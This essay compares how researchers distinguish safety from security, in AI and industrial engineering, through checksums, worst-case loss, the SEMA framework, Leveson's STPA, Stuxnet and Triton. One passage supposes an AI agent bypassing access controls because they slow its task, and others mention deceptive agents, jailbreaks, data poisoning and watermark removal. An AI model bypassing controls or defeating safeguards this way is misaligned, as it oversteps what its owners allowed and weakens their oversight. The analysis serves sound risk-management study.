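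Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue for this distinction in AI. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, institutions or the environment, even when a system's inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem involves an adversary, a vulnerability and an asset, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). For example, it is a safety problem if a medical model misreads an X-ray because of a blemish in the image, but a security problem if the cause is false examples that someone planted in its training data.

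Lin and colleagues recommend a single risk management process for both safety and security, rather than separate departments. They worry that people who use the two words loosely will choose the wrong methods, and they illustrate this with an example from computer networking.

### The checksum and the authentication code

Suppose Alice sends her bank an instruction to pay 1,500 pounds, over a line that sometimes garbles digits. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the clerk, Bob, can detect errors. A simple checksum is the remainder after dividing the amount by 97, though real networks use more elaborate formulas. For 1,500 the remainder is 45, so Alice sends "1500, 45". If noise changes this to "1700, 45", Bob divides 1,700 by 97, gets a remainder of 51 instead of 45, and asks Alice to send the message again.

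A randomly garbled message would pass this check about one time in 97. With a 32-bit checksum, it would pass about one time in four billion, which is good enough for most purposes.

Now suppose Eve controls the line and wants the bank to pay 9,500 pounds. She knows the formula, because everyone on the network must know it. She divides 9,500 by 97, gets a remainder of 91, and sends "9500, 91". The message passes Bob's check. A longer checksum would not help him, since Eve can recalculate a long one as easily as a short one. The one-in-four-billion figure depended on errors arriving without regard to the checksum, but Eve calculates the checksum to match her change.

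Alice needs a message authentication code instead. She and Bob share a secret key k, and she calculates the code, S = MAC(m, k), from the message m and the key. Bob repeats the calculation with his copy of the key. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she cannot work out the matching code.

She may then steal the key instead, or record a genuine instruction and send it again next week, code included, so that the bank pays twice. *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (Kriaa, 2016) describes such replay attacks as a danger to industrial control systems, which depend on fresh sensor readings. To stop replays, Alice must number or date her messages. She would not have needed to do this if noise on the line were the only threat, because noise does not adapt to her defences.

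The two problems in the example overlap, but a solution to one does not always solve the other. As Kriaa points out and Lin and colleagues do not, an authentication code also detects accidental corruption, so engineers can sometimes drop the checksum and use the authentication code for both jobs. A checksum cannot replace an authentication code, as Eve demonstrated. Some of the codes engineers use against noise also contain enough extra information to repair a damaged message, which an authentication code cannot do.

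### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the same difference as one between two mathematical problems. Work on safety usually tries to minimise the expected loss:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], where x is drawn from D.

Here θ (theta) stands for everything the designers can choose, such as a model's weights. The conditions the system meets on a particular occasion are x, and their distribution D is how often each occurs. L(θ, x) is the loss when a system with design θ meets conditions x, and E is the average over all conditions, weighted by D.

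Work on security tries to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can cause:

min over θ of max over a in A of L(θ, a).

A is the set of actions open to the adversary, and a is one of them. The designers choose θ first. The adversary then looks at the result and picks the action that does the most damage. D is no longer in the formula because it no longer matters how often an action would have happened by chance.

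A program that handles payment requests could have one of two designs. Design 1 loses £10,000 on one request in a million, Design 2 loses £100 on one request in a thousand, and neither loses anything on other requests. The expected loss per request is £10,000 × 0.000001 = £0.01 for Design 1 and £100 × 0.001 = £0.10 for Design 2. At a million requests a day, Design 1 would lose about £10,000 daily and Design 2 about £100,000, so an engineer who expects only honest customers should choose Design 1.

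A thief who discovers which requests cause the losses can send one of them a thousand times a day. This costs the owner of Design 1 another £10 million daily, and the owner of Design 2 another £100,000, so an engineer who expects thieves should choose Design 2. The figure of one in a million measured how often ordinary customers happened to send the bad request, and is no guide to how often a thief will send it. Qi and colleagues remark that an attacker who controls the route to such a fault can exploit it every time. The thief has to find the request first, but random guessing would take about a million attempts, which a computer could make quickly if nobody stopped it.

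Kriaa repeats a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its designers wanted the doors to unlock if the car rolled over in a crash, so they made the doors unlock when there was heavy pressure on the roof. A thief who was caught explained that he jumped on the roof. The designers' rule was reasonable among ordinary drivers, because heavy pressure on the roof almost always meant an accident, but it stopped being reasonable once someone had a motive to imitate an accident.

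Adversaries also invalidate the usual risk calculation for redundant parts, which assumes that the parts fail independently. A saboteur who has learned to jam one of the two gas valves can jam the other in the same way. Kriaa notes that redundancy may not improve security, because it can duplicate a vulnerability.

Records of past attacks are also a poorer guide to the future than records of accidents. The chance of an attack depends on who the attackers are, what they know and what they want, and all of these can change within a week. Kriaa reports that safety engineers widely accept probabilities, but security engineers don't always.

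Neither discipline follows its formula strictly. If A includes everything an adversary could conceivably do, the largest loss will be enormous for every design, and the formula will be no help in choosing between them. Security engineers therefore restrict A. They might assume that attackers can send messages to a system but cannot bribe its operators, which is partly a judgement about what is likely. Safety engineers, meanwhile, often plan for bad cases rather than average ones. Leveson's definition of a hazard, in her chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, refers to worst-case conditions in the environment. The remaining difference is that a saboteur looks for the weakest point in a sea wall and a storm does not.

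The two aims can also conflict. In adversarial training, developers alter inputs to fool a model and then train it to handle the altered versions. This makes the model harder to fool, but Qi and colleagues cite research in which it also made models less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital whose scanner software only receives scans from its own machines might reasonably decide against adversarial training, while a company filtering messages from the public might accept the lower accuracy.

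Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text or images as the work of an AI, are another case. They are useful when people pass on AI-generated text without trying to disguise it. But someone who wants to disguise it can reword it until the pattern disappears, and this may be impossible to prevent. Qi and colleagues warn that legislators write rules suited to undisguised text and expect them to handle deliberate disguise too.

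### Four differences and one recommendation

Qi and colleagues organise the contrast under four headings, of which this choice between expected and worst-case loss, or "problem framing", is one.

Safety and security also have different objectives. People who work on safety try to stop a system from harming the world around it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Those who work on security try to protect the system itself, for instance by preventing outsiders from extracting private records from a model's training data.

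Safety and security also differ in their threat models, meaning their assumptions about where trouble will come from. Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, and security researchers have mostly studied attacks. This difference matters when companies train language models to refuse harmful requests. Developers collect examples of such requests and train the model to refuse them, which reduces the expected loss over requests of that kind. Attackers then look for other kinds. Qi and colleagues think it would be a mistake to dismiss the training for this reason, because it does reduce accidental harm. It should be judged separately on how well it prevents accidents and how well it resists attacks.

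The last heading is governance and liability. Aviation has separate rules and staff for safety and security. The law may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. If a company releases a model with no safeguards and it harms someone, an American court could hold the company liable. If the company followed the best available practice and a user deliberately defeated the safeguards, the court might decide that the user's action broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues present this as a possibility because the law on AI is unsettled.

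The paper recommends that anyone managing the risks of AI should name both aims explicitly, whatever definitions they prefer. It gives the hypothetical example of academics who campaign for "AI safety" regulation and assume that this includes security. Officials who learned to separate the two words then write regulations that cover only accidents, and nobody notices that security has been left out. The paper supports this worry with cases from medical devices, nuclear negotiations and research funding.

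This position is more modest than that of Lin and colleagues, and easier to defend. The academics and officials could avoid the mistake by writing "accidents and attacks" in the regulation, without agreeing on what "safety" means. But Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security differently under two of the four headings. Under "objective" the test is what gets harmed, and under "threat model" it is whether anyone intends the harm. The two tests usually give the same answer, but not always.

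### Two axes in the SEMA framework

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) addressed this difficulty before the current debate about AI. It covers critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to work together but use "safety" and "security" in incompatible ways. Misunderstandings early in a project can waste time and leave some risks unaddressed. Some languages make this worse by having a single word for both, such as *Sicherheit* in German and *anquan* in Chinese. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security.

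Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet reviewed existing definitions and found two main distinctions behind them, one between malicious and accidental causes, and the other between harm that a system does to its environment and harm that the environment does to the system. Their SEMA framework (system, environment, malicious, accidental) treats these distinctions as two independent axes and adds a third possibility to the second axis, that a system harms itself. Each industry can use the framework to mark the area its own definition of "safety" covers, without having to adopt a common definition. When Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet did this for power grids, nuclear power stations and telecommunications, they found inconsistencies and overlaps.

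Four AI examples show how the axes can disagree.

| Event | Cause | Direction of harm | Name by cause | Name by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose because of a gap in its training data | Accidental | System to environment | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model weights | Malicious | Environment to system | Security | Security |
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners | Malicious | System to environment | Security | Safety |
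| A flood in a data centre destroys the only copy of a model | Accidental | Environment to system | Safety | Security |

Two people could agree on every fact about the fraudster and the flood and still disagree about which is a safety problem and which is a security problem. Harm that a system does to itself adds another disagreement. Suppose an AI agent stops because it has filled its own disk with records of its work. This is a safety problem if the terms are defined by the cause of harm, but neither a safety nor a security problem if they are defined by its direction. Most engineers would probably call it a reliability problem.

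The direction of harm is also hard to use as a test when harm occurs in stages. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes control of a self-driving car and makes it crash. The environment first harms the system, which then harms the environment. They call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure, so the direction of harm classifies each stage but not the whole event. *Safety and Robustness*, an online guide to terms in the field, points out that protecting the environment from a system also requires protecting the system from its environment.

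Cause is more useful than direction for choosing methods. The owners of the data centre can prepare for a flood with weather records and a copy of the model in another city, and an expert on burglars could add little. Direction is more useful for working out who bears the loss. A company that loses its weights suffers directly, so it has a strong reason to guard them. The pensioners bear their own losses, so the company may need outside pressure before it spends money on preventing them.

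### Opposed objectives

Blokland and Reniers, safety and security researchers at Delft University of Technology, distinguish safety from security in terms of people's objectives and intentions. Their chapter in the collection by Bieder and Pettersen Gould starts from the international standard definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". They define safety as a condition in which negative effects on objectives are unlikely, and security as one in which *intentional* negative effects are unlikely. This makes security a part of safety, in the wide sense of "safety" that includes deliberate harm. They still think security needs its own name and tools.

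They explain why by picturing each party's objectives as an arrow. If two arrows point the same way, the parties want the same thing. If the angle between the arrows is more than 90 degrees, one party can make progress only by setting the other back. When one party moves one unit along its own arrow, the other gains the cosine of the angle between them, so it gains half a unit at 60 degrees, gains nothing at 90 degrees, and loses half a unit at 120 degrees. A terrorist's objectives may be at nearly 180 degrees to those of the society under attack.

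Statistics are less useful in security because the people involved have opposed objectives. Almost everyone wants to avoid injury, so accidents in many places provide comparable data, but an opponent whose plan has failed will invent another. Blokland and Reniers therefore recommend game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose. The worst-case formula describes a simple game of this kind.

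Nobody has measured these angles, and conflicting objectives are not enough to define a security problem. Two bakeries on the same street have opposed objectives, since each wants the other's customers, but neither has a security problem until one puts sand in the other's flour. Blokland and Reniers exclude ordinary competition by also requiring intentional harm, but a bakery might also cut its prices to hurt the other. The definition would still need a rule about which ways of hurting a rival are acceptable.

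Their idea still has an advantage, because it doesn't depend on malice. An AI agent might bypass access controls just because they slow down its task. Its objective would conflict with its owner's on that point, even though no one wished the owner harm. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post in favour of separating AI safety from AI security, puts deceptive agents under safety and keeps security for malicious humans. This division is tidy, but it assigns the agent to people more used to studying accidents than intruders.

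### Cases that are hard to classify

People often have to act before they know whether anyone intended the harm. Suppose a developer finds thousands of wrong labels in a model's training data, put there by either a careless contractor or an attacker. The developer has to remove them either way, and Leveson replies to the argument from intent that intent is irrelevant to preventing a loss. But what the developer should do next depends on the cause. Better instructions should reduce a contractor's honest mistakes, whereas an attacker will read them and plant labels that comply. Even if the developer never finds out the cause, it makes sense to plan for both.

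Curious users are harder to classify under any definition based on malice. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area where people attack AI systems for amusement, and they cite Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for its offensive messages. Someone who spends an evening getting a chatbot to swear does not want to hurt anybody, but is deliberately trying to make a safeguard fail and tries a new approach whenever one is blocked. If a safeguard withstands 99.9 percent of such attempts and a million people try once each, about a thousand will succeed, and only one of them has to post the method online for everyone else to be able to copy it.

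Its methods therefore make this a security problem. The definitions can cover it if they refer to what the person is trying to do to the system and ignore the motive. Lin and colleagues describe an adversary as someone who wants to cause harm, achieve unauthorised objectives or disrupt operations, and making a chatbot swear is an unauthorised objective. The user who wants the safeguard to fail is also directly opposed, in terms of Blokland and Reniers's arrows, to the company that wants it to hold.

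The careless insider fits this view less well. Lin and colleagues include malicious insiders among their adversaries but not careless ones. If an employee leaves a password in a public file, a defender of the strict separation can say that the employee has accidentally created a vulnerability, which matters because an adversary may find it. Qi and colleagues likewise mention weak and shared passwords as security matters.

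But suppose the employee emails a list of patients to the wrong address, with no adversary involved. Under the definitions of Lin and colleagues, this is unintended harm and so a safety problem. Security staff usually deal with it, though, because the patients have lost confidentiality and because security staff have the remedies. Encrypting the list would have prevented both the stranger who received it and a thief from reading it. Ware's task force covered accidental disclosure and deliberate penetration in the same report, presumably for similar reasons. The presence of an adversary is a good guide to which methods will work, but a poorer guide to which department should handle the problem.

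Misuse of a model that works as designed is the hardest case for this view. Lin and colleagues sort misuse by intent. They treat it as a safety matter when a patient relies on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, and as a security matter when an attacker tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code. The second case is an attack on the system because it uses a jailbreak, an input crafted to get past a model's safeguards.

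A fraudster writing to pensioners may not need to attack the chatbot. A polite letter asking someone to confirm their bank details looks much the same whether a bank or a fraudster requests it, and the chatbot writes it exactly as its developers intended. The harm is intentional, so it falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of safety. It also falls outside their definition of security, because nobody has attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, and its confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Yet in the same paper they list intentional misuse as an example of a security problem, which their definition doesn't support.

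Qi and colleagues instead treat preventing malicious use as an aim of safety, because the harm falls on the outside world, and protecting the safeguards from people who want to defeat them as an aim of security. This division works well for jailbreaks, but it is less useful when no safeguard could tell a fraudster's request from a bank's.

The company could instead watch for accounts that produce thousands of similar letters. The fraudster would respond by spreading the work over many accounts, and the company would have to look for links between them. Countering the fraudster takes people who are used to thinking about adversaries, even though the chatbot has no fault to repair. One could therefore widen the definition of security to cover every harm that involves an adversary, whether or not the adversary attacks the system. The security team would then also have to decide which questions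 about poisons or viruses a model should answer, so it would need toxicologists and virologists as well as experts on intruders.

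## The view that safety and security are one problem

If we widen "security" to cover every harm that involves an adversary, the security team takes over much of the safety team's work. Leveson widens "safety" instead. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), her chapter in the collection edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, she defines safety as freedom from losses and lets a system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. Losses may include deaths, injuries, damaged equipment, pollution, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. The definition doesn't restrict the causes, so a fire counts whether a loose wire or an arsonist started it, and security is therefore part of safety.

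Leveson thinks people can define safety as they like, and notes that commercial aviation has traditionally measured it by the number of aircraft destroyed. Her own definition comes from the American defence industry after the Second World War. She cares about which definition helps engineers prevent losses, so the fair way to test hers is to see what engineers would do with it.

Much of Leveson's case depends on how safety engineers use the word "hazard". They use it for conditions that designers and crews can prevent, such as an aircraft flying too close to a mountain. The mountain itself is not a hazard, because no designer can remove it. An attacker is like the mountain. The owners of a power station cannot get rid of everyone who wants to damage it, and Leveson considers it virtually impossible to keep such people out of computers with outside connections. But the owners can try to keep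 the station out of any state in which an intruder could cause a loss. She defines a vulnerability as a weakness that leaves a product open to a loss, and treats it as basically equivalent to a hazard.

Intent then adds only a few possible causes to the analysis. Leveson gives the example of an airliner that brakes automatically after touchdown. One hazard is that it slows too little, which could happen if the braking computer receives no signal that the wheels are on the ground. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, or a sensor may have failed. To cover security, the analyst adds to the same list that someone might send a false wheel speed, block the true one, or cut the power to the sensors. The losses, hazards and unsafe action stay the same.

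Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare this approach to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. One repair can defeat several kinds of attacker, including some that nobody has thought of, while a list of known threats goes out of date whenever attackers invent a new method. Even so, it is still useful to know what attackers are capable of.

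### The centrifuges at Natanz

Leveson's main example is Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's nuclear programme. She refers to a reactor, but the machines were centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The loss was damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard was that they could spin fast enough to damage themselves. The engineers therefore needed to enforce the constraint that no centrifuge ever exceed a maximum speed.

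A command to speed up breaks this constraint if the centrifuge is already at its maximum. An operator or a computer might give that command because the speed reading is too low, either through an honest error or because an attacker has falsified it. In both cases, a mechanical limiter would stop the centrifuge from going too fast, and an analogue speed gauge could show operators the true speed. Leveson concludes that the engineers do not need to know whether the cause was an error or an attack.

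The figures in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggest that a limiter set at 1,100 revolutions a second would have blocked the part of the attack that sped up the centrifuges. Their standard speed was about 1,064 revolutions a second, and Stuxnet was programmed to raise it to 1,410 for 15 minutes. At that speed the rotor wall would move at 443 metres a second, and the aluminium rotor could withstand about 440 to 450. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak. These centrifuges often broke anyway, and the researchers call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, not a proven one.

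Stuxnet did not work quite as Leveson describes. According to Albright and colleagues, it took over the controller and issued the speed commands itself, so it did not need a false reading to provoke them. If anything, this helps her argument, because her remedy would still have worked.

But the limiter would not have stopped other parts of the attack. About 27 days after speeding up the centrifuges, Stuxnet commanded them to slow almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. A rotor that slows down with gas inside it can become unbalanced and break. The engineers would have needed another constraint, such as removing the gas before a rotor slows.

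An earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges' protection system. Langner (2013), who spent three years analysing the program, thinks nobody would have discovered this version if the attackers had not followed it with the cruder one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes how it appears to have exploited the plant's emergency response. The attack closed fast-acting valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a group and left the valves on the other 54 open. It could continue until the pressure near where gas entered reached five times its normal value, which a speed limiter would not have prevented.

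An engineer using Leveson's approach could add a constraint on pressure too. Nourian and Madnick, in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, applied the approach to Stuxnet and concluded that it can identify such threats at the design stage. But they already knew what Stuxnet had done, so their study is better evidence that the approach can describe the attack than that engineers would have foreseen it. Engineers can also overlook a constraint when planning for accidents, and the omission may cause no accident for years, but attackers will look for missing constraints.

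### Faults, errors and failures

Computer scientists arrived at a similar view through the idea of dependability. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), built on an effort begun in 1980 to agree on a common vocabulary. They write that dependability specialists had come to see accidental faults as only part of their problem, while security specialists, who had concentrated on confidentiality, had realised that they needed to pay more attention to integrity and availability.

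The taxonomy describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or the supposed cause, of an error.

The Mars Polar Lander's software went through the whole chain from fault to error to failure. The fault was a missing line of code, which lay dormant until the legs unfolded and sent a false touchdown signal. The error was the false record of a touchdown in the computer's memory, which would have been harmless if erased in time. The failure came when the software shut off the descent engines. One component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the software's failure was a fault in the spacecraft, and the spacecraft's own failure was the crash.

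Malicious faults fit into the same chain. If the programmers had written the missing line and a saboteur had deleted it, the error and the failure would have been the same. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, such as whether the fault is in hardware or software, whether it comes from nature or from people, and whether those people meant harm. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely, and only six of those are malicious. For example, an attacker might heat a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let software bypass the computer's security. If a broken fan caused the heat instead, the errors could be the same, but the fault would belong to a different class.

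An attack usually needs two faults, one outside the system and one inside that lets the outside one do harm. Avižienis and colleagues call the inside fault a vulnerability, and compare an intruder who exploits one to radiation that gets through because a device lacks shielding. Leveson uses the word differently. In her analysis of Natanz, the vulnerability is that the centrifuges could spin too fast, whereas Avižienis and colleagues would apply the word to whatever weakness let Stuxnet take over the controllers. Her claim that vulnerabilities and hazards are equivalent is true only in her sense of the word. Most security engineers would call a guessable password a vulnerability, but in her analysis it would be one possible cause of a hazard.

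The taxonomy lists five attributes of dependability: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability (the ability to undergo repairs and modifications). It defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Security shares availability and integrity with dependability and adds confidentiality. The shared attributes are stricter for security because they exclude unauthorised use or changes.

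### A disagreement among supporters of unity

Avižienis and colleagues group reliability and safety together, but Leveson has spent much of her career trying to keep them distinct. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) says that one of the most important steps towards safer healthcare is to stop equating the two.

The taxonomy, however, defines the two properties separately, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that attributes can conflict, as availability and safety sometimes do. Their real disagreement with Leveson is about what counts as a failure. For her, a part that meets its requirements has not failed, so an accident can happen without any failure. For Avižienis and colleagues, a service also fails if the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. By their definition, the computer at the English chemical reactor failed, even though it did exactly what its programmers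 had specified.

Much of the dispute is therefore about a word, but the analyses also start in different places. Avižienis and colleagues start from the service and ask how it could go wrong, while Leveson starts from the losses and asks what could lead to them. An engineer who thinks first about the service may be slower to notice a loss that occurs while the service is working well, as when a plant meets its production targets every day but releases poison.

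Neither approach provides a common measure for accidents and attacks. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged that specialists had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability and security. An engineer can put a broken fan and an attacker with a hairdryer in the same diagram, but has a failure rate only for the fan.

### When the attacker goes for the safety system

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system designed to shut down a petrochemical plant in an emergency. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) summarises the indictment, which calls the plant a refinery. Prosecutors allege that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others installed the Triton malware on the safety system. They say the intruders meant to disable it while everything appeared normal, so that they could damage the plant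 and injure people nearby. But the malware caused a fault that led the system to shut the plant down twice.

The shutdowns partly support the view that safety and security are one problem. A safety system that stops the plant when it detects a fault in itself can protect people whether a worn-out circuit or an intruder caused the fault. Here, though, it worked only because the malware had a flaw, which attackers can correct before trying again elsewhere. According to the Department of Justice, the same group studied similar American refineries in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers.

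Leveson's method can account for the Triton attack. The analyst adds the safety system to the model as another controller, whose unsafe action is failing to shut the plant down when the pressure is too high. The cause might be a broken sensor, a wrong setting or an intruder who has changed the program. One remedy would be a switch on the equipment itself that blocks remote changes to the program. The switch would also help prevent accidents, because a technician in an office could not change the wrong plant's settings by mistake.

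But the switch is now a protective device too. A technician may leave it in the wrong position, or take a bribe to do so. The analyst can add a lock to the switch and an alarm to the lock, but has to stop somewhere. If only accidents matter, failure rates help the analyst decide where. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. If the two are independent, an explosion should happen about once in 10,000 years, and the owners may decide that this is safe enough. If an attacker disables the safety system, an explosion should happen about once in ten years, and the attacker may be able to raise the pressure immediately. The owners then have to judge who might attack, how skilled the attackers are and how much effort they would make. Leveson's claim that intent is not very important does not hold for this decision.

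Intent can also affect which device engineers should choose. If accidents had been the only worry at Natanz, a second computer that cut the power above a certain speed might have worked as well as a mechanical limiter, and would have been easier to adjust. But an attacker who reached the first computer might also reach the second, whereas tampering with a mechanical limiter would probably require someone in the room. Leveson's limiter works well against both errors and attacks, but the possibility of attack is the best reason to prefer it to a computer.

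### Losses that injure nobody

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a company's AI model. Nobody is hurt, and the model works exactly as before. Leveson's definition of safety covers this theft if the company counts it as a loss. The handbook for STPA, her method of hazard analysis, gives the loss or leak of sensitive information as an example. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, quotes that passage in its guidance. Many people would find it odd to call the theft a safety problem, but Leveson could reply that she is free to choose her definition.

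The theft is a bigger problem for the method than for the definition. STPA works from a control diagram, which shows who sends commands to what and what information comes back. Yu et al. point out that someone can steal information without disturbing either. In their example of a car software update, a tester outside the car sends a request and the car's electronics respond. An analyst using the security version of STPA would ask what happens if the car accepts a false request or a valid response goes missing. But an eavesdropper does not appear in the diagram, because the requests and responses all work correctly. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, had found similar gaps when applying the method to the battery controls of a hybrid car.

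Yu et al. propose basing the analysis on a diagram that follows the data instead of the commands. This seems sensible, but it is a bigger change than adding a few causes at the end of a safety analysis. A defender of Leveson could reply that the old diagram would be enough if the analyst included the company's file server as a controller, whose unsafe action is to send the weights to a stranger. That would work for a simple download, but not if the thief copied the weights from a stolen backup disk, unless the analyst had already thought to follow the data everywhere the company keeps it.

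The theft fits more easily into the dependability taxonomy, which lists confidentiality as a separate attribute. Avižienis and colleagues also treat an organisation's security policy as part of the system's specification. If the policy forbids copying the weights, the theft is a security failure even though every user still gets correct answers. They admit that they lacked the space to give confidentiality the attention it deserved.

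Under Leveson's definition, somebody also has to decide whose losses count. The engineers at Natanz and the people who wrote Stuxnet would have disagreed about whether broken centrifuges were a loss. An AI company considering the theft of its model will think first of the money it spent on training and the advantage its competitors could gain. But the thief might remove the model's safeguards and sell it to fraudsters, and the people they cheat would suffer a loss too. The company would have prepared for that loss only if its analysts had counted strangers as stakeholders.

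## What happened when engineers tried to do safety and security together

Engineers began to analyse accidents and attacks together before anyone had settled the definitions. Most industrial control systems began as devices with no outside connections. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that designers concentrated on safety and took up security only after the devices had joined networks. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) describes how the move to digital controls created new threats to the safety of industrial plants.

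In 2008 a teenager in the Polish city of Łódź changed tram points with a modified television remote control. Four trams derailed and 12 people were injured, as Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017) note in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*. Records of worn-out points would not have warned the tram company of this, and office computer security staff do not usually inspect tram tracks.

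### Braking an aircraft with STPA

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, became one of the main starting points for joint work on safety and security. She and John Thomas explain it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), using an airliner's wheel brakes as an example.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths and damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Brake failure is only one possible cause of this hazard, so it does not belong on the list, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook collisions in which the brakes work. The analyst can then divide the hazard into more specific ones, such as the aircraft slowing too little after landing, or slowing during take-off when it is already going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. The analyst inverts a hazard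 to get a constraint, for example that the aircraft must begin to slow within a set number of seconds of landing.

The second step is to draw the control diagram, with the crew at the top, a braking computer below them, and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The crew can arm the computer's automatic braking, switch the computer off, or bypass it and brake by hand. The computer needs a signal from switches that detect weight on the wheels to establish that the aircraft has landed, and it needs the wheel speeds to detect a skid. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the necessary information.

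In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Problem with the command | Example for automatic braking | Constraint on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The computer does not brake after landing, although the crew armed it | Brake after landing when armed |
| It comes in the wrong situation | The computer brakes during a normal take-off | Never brake during a normal take-off |
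| It comes at the wrong time | The computer brakes too long after touchdown | Brake within a set time of touchdown |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The computer stops braking while the aircraft is still going too fast to taxi | Keep braking down to taxiing speed |

The handbook describes this list of four types as provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of every situation in which a command would be dangerous. The analyst also keeps an unsafe command in the table even when it has a backup. If the computer doesn't brake after landing, the crew can brake by hand, but STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes they might not do so in time. In this respect STPA resembles security engineering, even when the analysis doesn't include an attacker.

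The last step is to explain why each unsafe command might occur. The computer may fail to brake after landing because it has lost power, because its program is wrong, or because a faulty switch indicates that the aircraft is still in the air. The brakes may also not carry out a correct command. To include security, the handbook adds the possibility that an adversary introduced the flaw in the program.

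STPA-Sec, the security extension that Leveson developed with William Young, has the same four steps, but the analyst looks for vulnerabilities instead of hazards. Other researchers later added prompts for the analyst to consider, such as whether someone could tamper with feedback or deliberately congest the path it takes. Suppose the analyst is explaining why the computer might brake during take-off. The cause could be a programming error or a technician who deliberately loads altered software from a laptop. A separate circuit that disconnects automatic braking whenever the engines are at take-off power would prevent the braking in either case, provided that the technician cannot alter the circuit from the same laptop.

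### Searching for what STPA-Sec misses

*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* reported gaps in STPA-Sec, such as its neglect of eavesdroppers. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) later tried to find out how much an analyst would miss and which other technique would best fill the gaps, in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*.

Their test case was ReVolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. They had already analysed it with STPA and STPA-Sec, and now added five other techniques one at a time. Diagrams of the data passing between components revealed five more threats, most of them due to missing encryption. Misuse cases, which describe what a hostile user might do, revealed two, and an attack tree revealed one. A diagram of the ship's operations also revealed one, that a malicious operator could install a program to record keystrokes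 and learn what cargo the ship was carrying. A diagram of the social relationships around the ship revealed nothing new.

The researchers also reversed the usual order and looked for security threats before unsafe commands. They found several more links that needed encryption, such as the one between the remote control and the ship's computer. Tampering with any of them could cause an unsafe command, so their vulnerability was a safety problem too. Torkildson and colleagues recommend analysing security both before and after safety.

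This is reasonable advice, but the evidence for it is thin. The team was going over a ship it had already studied, and people often notice more the second time whatever method they use. A fairer test would assign each order of analysis to a separate team that had never seen the ship.

Other comparisons are also small. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes one in which Wei and Madnick applied STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, a method based on misuse cases, to a system that updates cars' software over the air. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information from its creation to its deletion.

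### Tables of failures and attacks

Many safety engineers already used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst goes through a system part by part and records in a table how each part could fail, what would happen next, and how serious it would be. FMVEA, published in 2014, adds vulnerabilities, so the same table has rows for attacks as well as failures.

In FMVEA, as Chockalingam and colleagues describe it, an analyst scores an attack by rating the attackers' motivation, their capabilities, how easily they can reach the system, and how unusual the system is. The analyst adds the four ratings to get the "attack probability", then multiplies that by a severity rating to get the risk.

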